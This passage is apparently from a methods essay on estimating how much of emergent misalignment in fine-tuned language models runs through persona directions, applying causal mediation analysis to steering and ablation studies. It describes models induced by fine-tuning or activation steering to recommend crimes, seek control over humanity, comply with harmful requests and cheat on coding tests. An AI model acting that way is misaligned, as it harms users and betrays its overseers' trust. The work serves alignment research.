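In the drug trial, the treatment raises recovery by 20 points among patients without the enzyme, so the proportion eliminated is (46 − 20)/46, or 57%, almost twice the share removed. Fixing the enzyme as present in everyone instead gives a controlled effect of 50 points and a proportion of −9%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when treatment and mediator interact, the controlled direct effect depends on the level chosen for the mediator, and subtracting it from the total effect no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation.

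Computing the proportion eliminated for a language model requires ablating the direction in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Ablating it only in the fine-tuned model gives a different quantity, which in the drug trial would be (70 − 40)/46, or 65%. The same trial therefore gives 30%, 57% or 65%, depending on what "removing the enzyme" means.

Ablation is still useful because it shows whether a model can misbehave without using the direction at all, which may be what a safety team most wants to know. But it measures the fraction of fine-tuning's effect that passed through the direction only if the model's coordinate along that direction was near zero before fine-tuning. Researchers can easily check this coordinate and should report it.

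Steering harder than fine-tuning did similarly changes what the experiment measures. Adding three times the shift tests whether the direction can produce misalignment at all. If the original model never misbehaves, the fine-tuned model misbehaves in 30% of answers, and the original model misbehaves in 45% under strong steering, the formula for the share induced gives 150%. The result exceeds 100% because the steering moved the model further along the direction than fine-tuning did.

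Even correctly matched interventions can give shares below 0% or above 100%, because routes may oppose each other. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis directly but also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis themselves. If the direct route added three cases per 10,000 women and the prevented pregnancies removed one, the total effect would be two added cases, and the two routes would have shares of 150% and −50%. Fine-tuning would have similarly opposing effects if it strengthened a bad persona but also made the model more cautious.

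### Two routes to a misaligned answer

A toy example shows why the two shares differ. Suppose fine-tuning creates two routes to misaligned answers, one through the direction and one through everything else. In the fine-tuned model, each route is independently active on half of all answers. Neither route is active in the original model.

In one version, either route is enough to make the answer misaligned. The fine-tuned model then gives an aligned answer only when both routes are inactive, which happens a quarter of the time, so its misalignment rate is 75%. In the other version, an answer is misaligned only if both routes are active, and the rate is 25%.

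| | Either route suffices | Only both together suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, $m_0$ | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned model, $m_1$ | 75% | 25% |
| Direction reset, $m_{\text{reset}}$ | 50% | 0% |
| Only the direction changed, $m_{\text{only}}$ | 50% | 0% |
| Share removed | 33% | 100% |
| Share induced | 67% | 0% |

The other route has the same shares. When either route suffices, the two shares removed sum to 67% and the two shares induced sum to 133%. When both routes are necessary, the sums are 200% and 0%. Subtracting a direction's share from 100% therefore does not give the share of a second mechanism.

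The share induced by the direction and the share removed by undoing everything else always add up to 100%, as 67% and 33% do here. This is because giving the original model only the direction's new coordinate is the same as taking the fine-tuned model and resetting everything except that coordinate. Pearl proves the general result that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treated back to untreated.

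A researcher who runs only one of the tests can be badly misled. In the version where the behavior requires both routes, they would conclude from ablation experiments that the direction accounts for all of the behavior, and from experiments on the original model that it accounts for none. The epidemiologists' critique applies the same point to prevention. If the indirect effect is 50% of the total, one cannot infer that blocking the mediator would prevent half of the outcomes.

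The two shares can be equal even when the contributions don't simply add up. Suppose that half of the evaluation questions work in the first way and half in the second. The average rate is 50% in the fine-tuned model and 25% in each hybrid, so both shares are 50%, even though no single question has a share of 50%. Reporting the four rates for each question would reveal this.

The cut-off for misalignment also affects the shares. Pearl analyzes a model in which the outcome occurs when a direct push, a push through the mediator and some random noise together exceed a threshold. With his illustrative coefficients, the mediator supplies a third of the total push. His formulas then give the following results:

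- At a threshold that 12% of untreated cases exceed, the share removed is 39% and the share induced 28%.
- At a threshold that 88% of untreated cases exceed, the share removed is 27% and the share induced 40%.

A stricter judge can therefore change the shares even if the model stays the same. Emergent misalignment resembles the high-threshold case because original models rarely give misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. If contributions combine roughly as in Pearl's model, the share removed should exceed the share induced simply because misbehavior starts out rare.

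The gap between the shares is called the mediated interaction. It is the difference between the two versions of the indirect effect, and *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a book by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, lists it as one of four components of a total effect. In the drug trial it is 14 − 3.5 = 10.5 points. In the toy model it is 25 points when both routes are needed and −25 points when either one is enough.

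Several directions may also interact with each other. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, therefore split a total effect into a direct part, one indirect part for each mediator, and a leftover term for interactions among mediators. To get a network whose concepts contribute additively, they had to train it with a penalty on the gap between the total change and the sum of each concept's separate contribution. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so testing five directions one at a time and adding up their shares is unreliable, and the subspace they span needs its own test.

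### How precise a share can be

Misalignment rates are often low, and a ratio of two small counts is imprecise. Suppose the original model gives no misaligned answers, the fine-tuned model gives 20 out of 400, and resetting the direction reduces this to 8. The share removed is 12/20, or 60%.

With $m_0 = 0$, the share removed is 1 minus the ratio of the two rates, here 0.4. A standard way to get an interval is to work with the logarithm of that ratio, whose standard error is approximately

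$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{8} - \frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{400}} \approx 0.41$$

The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives ratios from 0.18 to 0.90. The 95% interval for the share removed therefore runs from about 10% to 82%, so the data are compatible with the direction accounting for little of the effect or for most of it.

Higher rates of misaligned answers make the estimate of the share much more precise. With 160 misaligned answers before the reset and 64 after it, again out of 400, the share is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 48 to 69%.

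The calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, although they are usually 50 answers to each of eight questions. Suppose one question accounts for 14 of the 20 misaligned answers before the reset and 2 of the 8 afterwards, while the counts for the other seven questions, which total 6, do not change. The share removed is then 60% overall but zero for the other seven questions.

A cluster bootstrap takes this into account. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) use one in a related setting in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the observations for each, recompute the effect, and repeat this 1,000 times. In the example above, about a third of such draws would leave out the decisive question, so the interval would reach down to zero. With eight questions, clustering usually widens the interval,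 and extra answers to the same questions cannot fix that. It doesn't always widen it, because asking the same questions before and after the reset cancels some of the variation between them.

When $m_0$ is not zero, its uncertainty enters both shares through the denominator. If fine-tuning has added little misalignment, some bootstrap draws will have a denominator near zero and give extreme ratios. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* had this problem with a rare outcome and a small effect, and averaged the indirect and total effects over all the draws before dividing. Fieller's theorem gave very similar intervals. Its interval contains every share $s$ for which the numerator minus $s$ times the denominator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the denominator could be zero, the interval may be unbounded, which correctly reflects how poorly the share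 can be estimated when fine-tuning adds little misalignment.

### Subtracting a random control

To allow for the general effect of altering a network, one can subtract the result of a random control. If $m_{\text{random}}$ is the fine-tuned model's rate after the same intervention with a random direction, the share specific to the chosen direction is

$$\text{net share removed} = \frac{m_{\text{random}} - m_{\text{reset}}}{m_1 - m_0}$$

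For the share induced, one likewise subtracts the rate that a random shift produces in the original model.

Suppose the random control reduces the 20 misaligned answers to 17, while the chosen direction reduces them to 8. The net share removed is (17 − 8)/20, or 45%. The log-ratio method gives an interval from 0.21 to 1.08 for the ratio of 8 to 17. Because this interval includes 1, the chosen direction may do no better than a random one, even though the interval for the original 60% excluded zero. Averaging over many random directions makes $m_{\text{random}}$ more precise and shows how much the controls vary.

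The control has to move the activation as far as the intervention does. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1.4% of an activation's length, so ablating it barely changes anything. Ablating a persona direction may remove a large component, which makes ablating a random direction of the same rank too weak a control. A fairer control shifts the activation along the random direction by as much as the real intervention moved it.

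Subtraction also assumes that the general and specific effects are additive, which the two-route example gives some reason to doubt. Publishing all the rates lets readers try other comparisons.

### Percentages that are not shares of misbehavior

Other percentages in this literature look like shares but measure something else, and variance explained is probably the easiest to mistake for one. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then collected the fine-tuned model's activations on unrelated prompts and found the directions along which they varied most. The top ten directions explained 60 to 70% of the variance. Gulati and Raval conclude that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

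But this is variance in the fine-tuned model's activations, not in the change that fine-tuning made or in behavior. The original model's activations might be just as concentrated. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation first, so part of the 60 to 70% may come from an offset that all the activations share.

The share of variance a direction explains can be very different from its causal share. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 99 and no influence on the answer, while another has a variance of 1 and entirely determines whether the answer is misaligned. The first explains 99% of the variance but has a share removed of 0%, while the second explains 1% and has a share removed of 100%.

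Gulati and Raval also ran an intervention, and its results look much less impressive than the variance figure. They computed the average shift in activations from the original to the fine-tuned model and subtracted multiples of it. A multiple of 1 would match the training's own shift, and the nearest they tried was 1.1. Their outcome is an average misalignment score from 0 to 100, based on the worst of three answers to each question, so it is not a misalignment rate. One can still put it into the formula:

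| | Misalignment score | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.4 | |
| Fine-tuned model | 70.7 | |
| 1.1 times the shift subtracted, layer 20 or 25 | 55.3 | 22% |
| 1.7 times the shift subtracted, layer 20 | 50.4 | 29% |
| 1.7 times the shift subtracted, layer 25 | 69.1 | 2% |

Gulati and Raval suspect that the poor result in the last row comes from steering so hard that the answers lost coherence. The experiment subtracted a single average direction, so it doesn't test the ten-component subspace, which might do better. It does show that explaining 60 to 70% of the variance can't be assumed to mean accounting for 60 to 70% of the misbehavior.

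Papers use cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1, to show that directions from different fine-tunes resemble each other. Suppose fine-tuning pushes activations along a direction $w$, and a researcher ablates an estimate $v$ whose cosine with $w$ is 0.3. That is far beyond chance, since random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute value. But ablating $v$ removes only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the push along $w$. With a cosine of 0.8, it would remove 64%. Misbehavior may not drop by the same percentage, because a push that falls below some threshold may lose its entire effect.

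A direction may correlate with misbehavior without causing it. For example, a model that has just written a hostile sentence may represent hostility more strongly because of that sentence. Rountree and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier whose "has red plumage" concept is active on every picture of a cardinal, while the prediction depends on "has crest". Removing the plumage concept would not change the prediction, so the share removed would be zero despite the perfect correlation. A correlation across training checkpoints is even weaker evidence, since almost anything that grows during training will correlate with a growing misalignment rate.

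Kumaran and colleagues do use mediation analysis to calculate a percentage, but for a different effect. They steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers to multiple-choice questions. At the strongest settings, the model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered toward high confidence. The researchers attribute 67.1% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence from the "decline" option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

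In this analysis, the direction is the treatment and measured confidence is the mediator, so 67.1% is the fraction of steering's effect that passes through measured confidence. It does not measure what fraction of the model's ordinary refusals to answer the direction accounts for. Measuring that would require removing the direction from an unsteered model. The confidence measure is also very close to the outcome, because the model picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

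The percentages in that study don't sum to 100% either. On the logarithmic scale that Kumaran and colleagues use, the total effect is −0.82, the two indirect effects are −0.55 and −0.22, and the remaining direct effect is −0.32. The parts add up to −1.09, or about 133% of the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the nonlinear scale and consider the relative sizes still interpretable. That seems reasonable for judging which pathway is larger, but the 67.1% can't be converted directly into percentage points of behavior.

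## Sufficiency: adding a direction to an aligned model

Adding a single vector to the activations of a well-behaved model can make it recommend crimes or wish for power over all humanity, without any change to its weights. To conclude from this that fine-tuning misaligns a model in the same way, one needs four premises:

1. Adding the direction makes the aligned model misbehave. This shows that the model is able to behave this way with the weights it already has.
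2. An equally large push along other directions does not. This ties the effect to the chosen direction.
3. The push is no larger than the shift that fine-tuning causes. The direction could then be contributing to the fine-tuned model's misbehavior, and the result is an estimate of the share induced.
4. The steered model misbehaves in the same ways as the fine-tuned one. The direction could then account for the whole pattern of misbehavior and not just a part of it.

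Every study below supports the first premise. The evidence for the other three is much thinner.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues chose as candidates the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most on average across nine misaligned fine-tunes, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at a strength of 0.4, where 1 is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect.

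Their grader was stricter than the usual one. It rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5 and counted only 4 and 5 as misaligned, so an answer that only expressed a desire for money or power in reply to a leading question did not count. They also replaced incoherent answers with new samples.

The toxic persona latent, tenth in the ranking by activity, had the strongest effect. The more of it OpenAI added, the more often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, in the style of a comically evil character. When offered one wish, for example, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering against the latent reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, it almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not the misalignment caused by bad legal information.

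Most of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or fiction. Wang and colleagues gave them names such as "sarcastic advice", "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative". Their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents, but they are not all the same direction.

The toxic persona latent also separates misaligned from aligned models perfectly, since its activity on the evaluation prompts rose more in every misaligned fine-tune than in any aligned one. Some of this separation is due to selection, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the latents by how much their activity rose in many of the same models. However, they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant latents.

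The latent tracks misaligned behavior less closely outside this set of models. It became more active in models trained on data that was only 5% bad and in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, yet all these models scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. After fine-tuning on certain human-written datasets, GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers even though the latent stayed nearly inactive. Those answers were often close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they reflect a different phenomenon.

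### Results in open-weight models

In a 2025 post, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen reported similar persona latents in two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and released the SAEs they trained. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reused those SAEs and added two Gemma models from Google.

For each model, they made pairs of fine-tunes on medical, legal and security questions, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful ones. They ranked latents by the difference in activity within each pair, so that changes caused only by the subject matter, such as training on medical text, would cancel out. From the top 200 latents in each domain, they picked about 30 per model by hand, favoring those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation, toxicity or mockery.

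They then steered aligned models with each latent and asked the eight standard questions 30 times each. Like Wang and colleagues, they kept the steering strength that gave the highest misalignment rate with at most 10% incoherent answers. The baseline is the models fine-tuned on good answers, none of which gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

| Model | Latents tried | Latents that induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Rate with that latent | Rates of the misaligned fine-tunes |
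|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

In both Gemma models, a single latent produced more misalignment than any fine-tune did. It produced about as much in Llama and less in Qwen. The comparison slightly favors fine-tuning, because several fine-tunes exceeded the 10% limit on incoherence. Arditi and Chen had already reported three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the Qwen latents, even though the two groups selected latents differently.

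About 80% of the hand-picked latents had no such effect even though their descriptions looked promising, so a latent's description is weak evidence of what it does.

### Why the best of many looks better than it is

The 62.1% is the best result from 29 latents at several strengths each, and Vetter and colleagues used the same eight questions to choose the best latent and strength and to measure their effect. This inflates the result.

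The simpler one is chance. Suppose 30 latents all have a true misalignment rate of 5%. With 240 answers per latent, the standard error of each measured rate is about 1.4 percentage points. The highest of the 30 measured rates will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the "best" latent will appear to have a rate of about 8%. With 1,000 latents, it would appear to have a rate between 9 and 10%. Chance cannot produce the Gemma 3 figure, which amounts to 149 misaligned answers out of 240, but it matters for latents with rates of a few percent.

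The other way is a lucky fit to the questions, which sampling more answers does not correct. Suppose a latent makes a model misbehave in 80% of its answers to questions about power and in none of its other answers. If two of the eight questions are about power, its rate is 20%. If only two of 40 fresh questions are, the rate is 4%. Choosing the best latent favors those that happen to fit the questions used. For instance, one of the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 is named for megalomaniacal declarations, and one of the eight questions asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.

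The remedy is to choose the latent and its strength on one set of questions and report the rate of misaligned answers on another. Choosing the directions before seeing any results also works, and one experiment did this by pre-registering its subspace.

Wang and colleagues also chose and measured their latents on the same set of prompts, but their design and other results make a lucky fit less likely. They used 44 prompts, so any single question had less influence. The selected latents also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is a new measurement, although on the same prompts. When they ranked latents by activity on the training data, without using the evaluation prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, but two of the final ten fell outside the top 1,000.

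Steering experiments involve many other choices, which multiply the number of attempts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as making a model fill its answers with emojis. Changing only the text and token positions used to compute the direction moved the average success rate over three models between 20% and 48%. Those figures already use the best scores from a grid of layers and strengths. A direction may therefore fail because it was computed poorly, or succeed because it was selected from many attempts.

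### Whether another push would have done the same

Vetter and colleagues ran a good control on three of their models, steering each with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pool of 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most. The best coherent misalignment rate for random latents averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked latents. The researchers tested promising latents at a few extra steering strengths, which slightly favors the hand-picked group but cannot explain a gap of that size.

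This control is stricter than a random vector because every latent is a direction the model uses. But it does not cover Gemma 3 27B, the model that produced the 62.1% result. A single steering run on that model took three to five hours.

Random latents also do not settle whether the effect is specific to a bad persona. For that, one would compare the persona with other meaningful directions of the same size, perhaps for melodrama or for a harmless fictional character. The best illustration of why this matters comes from a study of a different task, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

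They gave one Qwen model and one Llama model prompts with ten worked examples of a simple task. Llama had to translate English words into Spanish, and Qwen had to put present-tense verbs into the past. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and tried to restore the right answer by adding a vector at one layer. They built this vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over unshuffled prompts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

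The score measures how much the log-probability of the right answer increases relative to that of an alternative. A score of 1 equals the increase from copying the last token's activations from the intact prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones. Each model answered 64 new prompts.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
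| Three meaningful directions of the same length | 0.612 to 0.665 | at most 0.085 |
| A random direction of the same length | 0.175 | at most 0.085 |
| The task's own vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| The activation from the intact prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

Of these large pushes, only the task's own vector helped much in Llama, but in Qwen all three meaningful alternatives did at least as well as the task's own vector. Qwen's vector scored three times as high as the random direction, so a researcher who had compared only those two might have concluded that the effect was specific.

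Two of the three alternatives come from the same task, as differences between activations on intact and shuffled prompts. Their success in Qwen is less surprising than that of the third, which is a vector for a different task.

No published result shows the same failure for the toxic persona latent, but there are hints that the directions that produce misalignment are not narrowly about evil. Besides the sarcasm and fiction latents, there is a "provocative" latent, described by Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, that is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, more than any other latent they tested. It also had the largest effect on a quite different fault, validating a user's beliefs in an undesirable way, which it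 raised by 40 points.

Several directions can also work similarly well for one behavior. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the older model Llama 2 7B, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in distinctly different directions depending on the prompts, but they performed similarly overall. So a direction that passes a random control may be only one of many that would.

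### How hard the push is

Shih and colleagues' table also shows that the effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural change is the median difference between activations on shuffled and intact prompts. Vectors of the natural length did almost nothing, and inserting the intact prompt's own activation at that layer did not help either. So the large vector does not recreate the state in which the model normally performs the task at that layer.

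Most studies of emergent misalignment do not compare the steering strength with the size of the change that fine-tuning makes. Wang and colleagues express strength relative to the typical length of an activation, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which screens SAE latents in a similar way, uses the median length. These scales make it easier to compare latents with each other. Wang and colleagues, like Vetter and colleagues, steer about as strongly as their limit on incoherence allows.

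A strength of 0.4 adds 40% of an activation's typical length along one direction at every token. This is a large push, since activations extend only slightly along a typical random direction. The comparison is rough because activations may vary more along a persona direction than along a random one.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, do measure the dose in the right units, as a multiple of the average shift in activations that fine-tuning causes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer to get a vector. Adding a layer's vector with $\alpha = 1$ reproduces fine-tuning's average shift at that layer. Their test measures willingness to comply with harmful requests, not the broader misbehavior that the eight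 standard questions are meant to catch. On one benchmark, StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned model gave coherent harmful answers to 62 of the 313 requests (19.8%), and the original model gave none.

With the vector added at layers 0 to 15, the results were:

| $\alpha$ | Coherent harmful answers | Percentage of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 27 | 8.6% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.8% |
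| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The drop at the end reflects a loss of coherence rather than a return to safe behavior. At $\alpha = 3$, 40 of the only 63 coherent answers were harmful, and at $\alpha = 5$ only four answers were coherent. Measured by the share induced, the vector accounts for 1/62, or 1.6%, of the added harmful answers at fine-tuning's own scale, and for 189% at two and a half times that scale. The headline figures in this literature resemble the 189% figure. The same formula gives 62.1/35.0, or 177%, for Gemma 3's best latent.

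The 1.6% is only a rough estimate of the true share, because the added shift does not fully match the one fine-tuning causes. The shift at layer 15 already contains much of what earlier layers contributed, so adding the full shift at each of 16 consecutive layers counts those contributions repeatedly and makes the total larger than fine-tuning's. But a shift averaged over coding prompts may be much smaller than the one fine-tuning causes on the harmful requests. The exact reset described in the previous section, applied token by token on the test questions, would avoid both problems.

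Cao and colleagues also tested how many directions are needed to reproduce the vector's effect. They projected the vector onto subspaces of increasing rank, restored its original length, and added it with $\alpha = 3$ at layers 22 to 25. The rate was 0% at rank 1, 3.8% at rank 2, 8.6% at rank 5 and 13.4% at rank 10, with no further gain at rank 15. The full vector gave 23.3% in their main comparison. They conclude that the harmful part is concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace. The leveling-off fits this conclusion, but one dimension recovered none of the full vector's effect and ten recovered little more than half.

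Even these rates are fairly unstable. With the same model, benchmark, layers and strength, the full vector gave 33.6% in another of their comparisons.

### Whether the misbehavior is the same

Wang and colleagues compared the behavior of steered and fine-tuned models on a wider set of prompts, grouped by type of misbehavior. A model's profile is its rate of misbehavior in each group. No fine-tuned model's profile matched the profile produced by steering with any single latent. For example, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its factual answers less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did reduce their accuracy.

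Models trained on insecure code were less misaligned than the other fine-tunes in every respect and notably less likely to give incorrect answers. Those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice to users. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent.

Wang and colleagues steered with one latent at a time, so it remains untested whether a handful of latents, mixed in different proportions, might reproduce every profile. That result would fit the few-directions claim, which allows for more than one direction. The data offer some support for it, because the latent that most readily produces absurd answers when added to GPT-4o is also more active in the models that give more such answers. However, that comparison had only one training run per dataset.

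The steered and fine-tuned models in Cao and colleagues' study also behave differently. Cao and colleagues scored each harmful answer from 0 to 100 for unrequested programming content. The average was 40 for the model fine-tuned on insecure code and 11 for the steered one. The steered model also complied with some requests that the fine-tuned model refused, which Cao and colleagues see as a reason to consider steering more dangerous. These differences mean that steering does not fully reproduce the fine-tuned model's behavior, which matters for the question of cause. OpenAI acknowledges a similar gap in a footnote, where it calls steering a "blunt instrument" and says that the steered model's answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly.

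Even a perfect behavioral match would not show that the mechanism is the same. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and found a 16-dimensional subspace that held this state. When they edited the state in that subspace, the model applied the next move to the edited state about 80% of the time. Steering with an averaged vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time. At most 13.4% of that vector's squared length lay in the subspace, so the two interventions led to similar answers through largely different changes to the activations.

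### What could cause an answer and what did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish latents that could cause an answer from those that did. They estimate the second with a method called attribution. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on a particular answer, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. The attribution of latent $i$ at that token is

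$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

The factor $-(g_t \cdot d_i)$ measures how much a small push along the direction would raise the answer's probability. The other factor measures how much further than average the activation already extends along the direction. A latent that could produce the answer but is no more active than usual gets a score of zero. Steering adds the activity artificially, so it gives no evidence about the second factor.

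They applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The "provocative" latent ranked first, so in this case the latent most able to cause misalignment also appears to have contributed to the fine-tuned model's misbehavior, which is better evidence than steering alone. However, the formula is a linear approximation that can be inaccurate for large changes, and it ranks latents without measuring how much of the misbehavior each accounts for.

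Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much fine-tuning strengthened a latent and how much misalignment the latent could induce. Adding a Gemma 3 latent for advocating lethal force to an aligned model produced a misalignment rate of 12.5%. Yet this latent was less active in the model trained on harmful security answers than in its well-trained counterpart, so an increase in the latent cannot explain why the harmfully trained model misbehaves.

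Cao and colleagues' results include mismatches between fine-tuning and steering in both directions. In one case, steering produced a behavior that fine-tuning had not. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code lowered its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 2.2% to 0.6%, but adding three times the resulting shift to the original model raised the rate to 20.5%. On a second benchmark, fine-tuning raised the rate from 4.3% to 8.0% and steering raised it to 34%.

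The reverse happened with Qwen3.5-27B and secure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests, but adding three times its average shift to the original model produced no harmful answers, and every answer was coherent. Cao and colleagues use this vector as a control to show that not every direction causes harm. It is a reasonably good control, although they did not match its length to that of the insecure-code vector. The result also shows that a fine-tuned model can misbehave in ways that its average shift does not reproduce.

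Steering does establish that the capacity for broad misbehavior exists before harmful fine-tuning, so training doesn't have to build a malicious character from nothing. Wang and colleagues also found a reason training might strengthen an existing persona. Adding the toxic persona latent to the original model made the answers in every wrong-advice dataset more probable and those in almost all the correct-advice datasets less probable. Fine-tuning on wrong advice could therefore reduce the loss by activating the latent. This makes the persona account considerably more plausible, but other changes to the model may also reduce the loss, and the fine-tuned model may rely on them more.

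Steering a misaligned fine-tune away from the direction comes closer to testing this. Steering Gemma 3 away from its harmful jailbreak persona lowered the misalignment rate from 35.0% to 5.4% in the medical fine-tune, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal one. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering against the latents that induced the most misalignment did not reliably reduce it across the three domains. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the opposite pattern, in which latents restore good behavior but do little to cause bad behavior. The amount of misalignment a direction can add to an aligned model is therefore a poor predictor of how much steering against it would remove from a misaligned one.

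## Necessity: removing a direction

If a model's misbehavior depends on a direction, removing that direction should make the model behave better. Researchers have tested this with three operations. Papers tend to describe all three as removing or suppressing the persona, although each tests something different.

- Ablation in a finished model: researchers fine-tune the model normally, then ablate the direction while the model answers the test questions. A lower misalignment rate means that the finished model's misbehavior depended on the direction.
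- Ablation throughout training: researchers ablate the direction whenever the model processes text during fine-tuning, then test the resulting model with nothing removed. A lower rate means that less misbehavior formed while the direction was unavailable.
- Steering away throughout training: researchers subtract a fixed multiple of the direction during fine-tuning, and again test the model without any intervention. This can make the model worse.

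Ablation and steering away have different effects during training because training changes each weight according to how the change would affect the loss. Ablation deletes whatever the earlier layers have written along the direction. Writing more or less there therefore doesn't affect the loss, and training doesn't push those layers to change how much they write. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, so the earlier layers can compensate by writing more. Suppose the model fits the training data best when an activation extends 5 units along the direction, and researchers subtract 4. Training then pushes the earlier layers to write 9, and all 9 units remain when the researchers stop subtracting for the test.

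Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies of Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their misalignment rates.

| Operation | Study | Model and training | No intervention | With intervention | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in a finished model | Drake and Eberstadt | 32B, full, medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | about 22% |
| Ablation in a finished model | Nadaf | 14B, LoRA, bad advice | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
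| Ablation throughout training | Drake and Eberstadt | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Ablation throughout training | Nadaf | 14B, LoRA, financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Steering away throughout training | Drake and Eberstadt | 7B, full, medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |

The results are best compared within a row, because Drake and Eberstadt count all answers to the usual eight questions, while Nadaf averages over 83 questions and leaves out answers on the training topic.

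### Ablation in a finished model

Drake and Eberstadt tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. They computed the difference of means between the model's own misaligned and aligned answers, then ablated that direction in a band of late layers. The misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while the proportion of coherent answers stayed about the same. Ablating a random direction left the misalignment rate at about 22%, and ablating a direction from an insecure-code fine-tune did not remove the behavior either.

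If the original model's rate was close to zero, the share removed is about 54%. With 800 answers per condition, the log-ratio method gives an interval of roughly 42 to 64%. This interval treats the answers as independent and reflects only one training run.

Ablating the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, but also made fewer answers coherent, so part of this further drop may come from answers turning into gibberish. But it also stopped later layers from writing the direction back, so the share of misaligned behavior that the direction accounts for across the whole network may be considerably higher than 54%.

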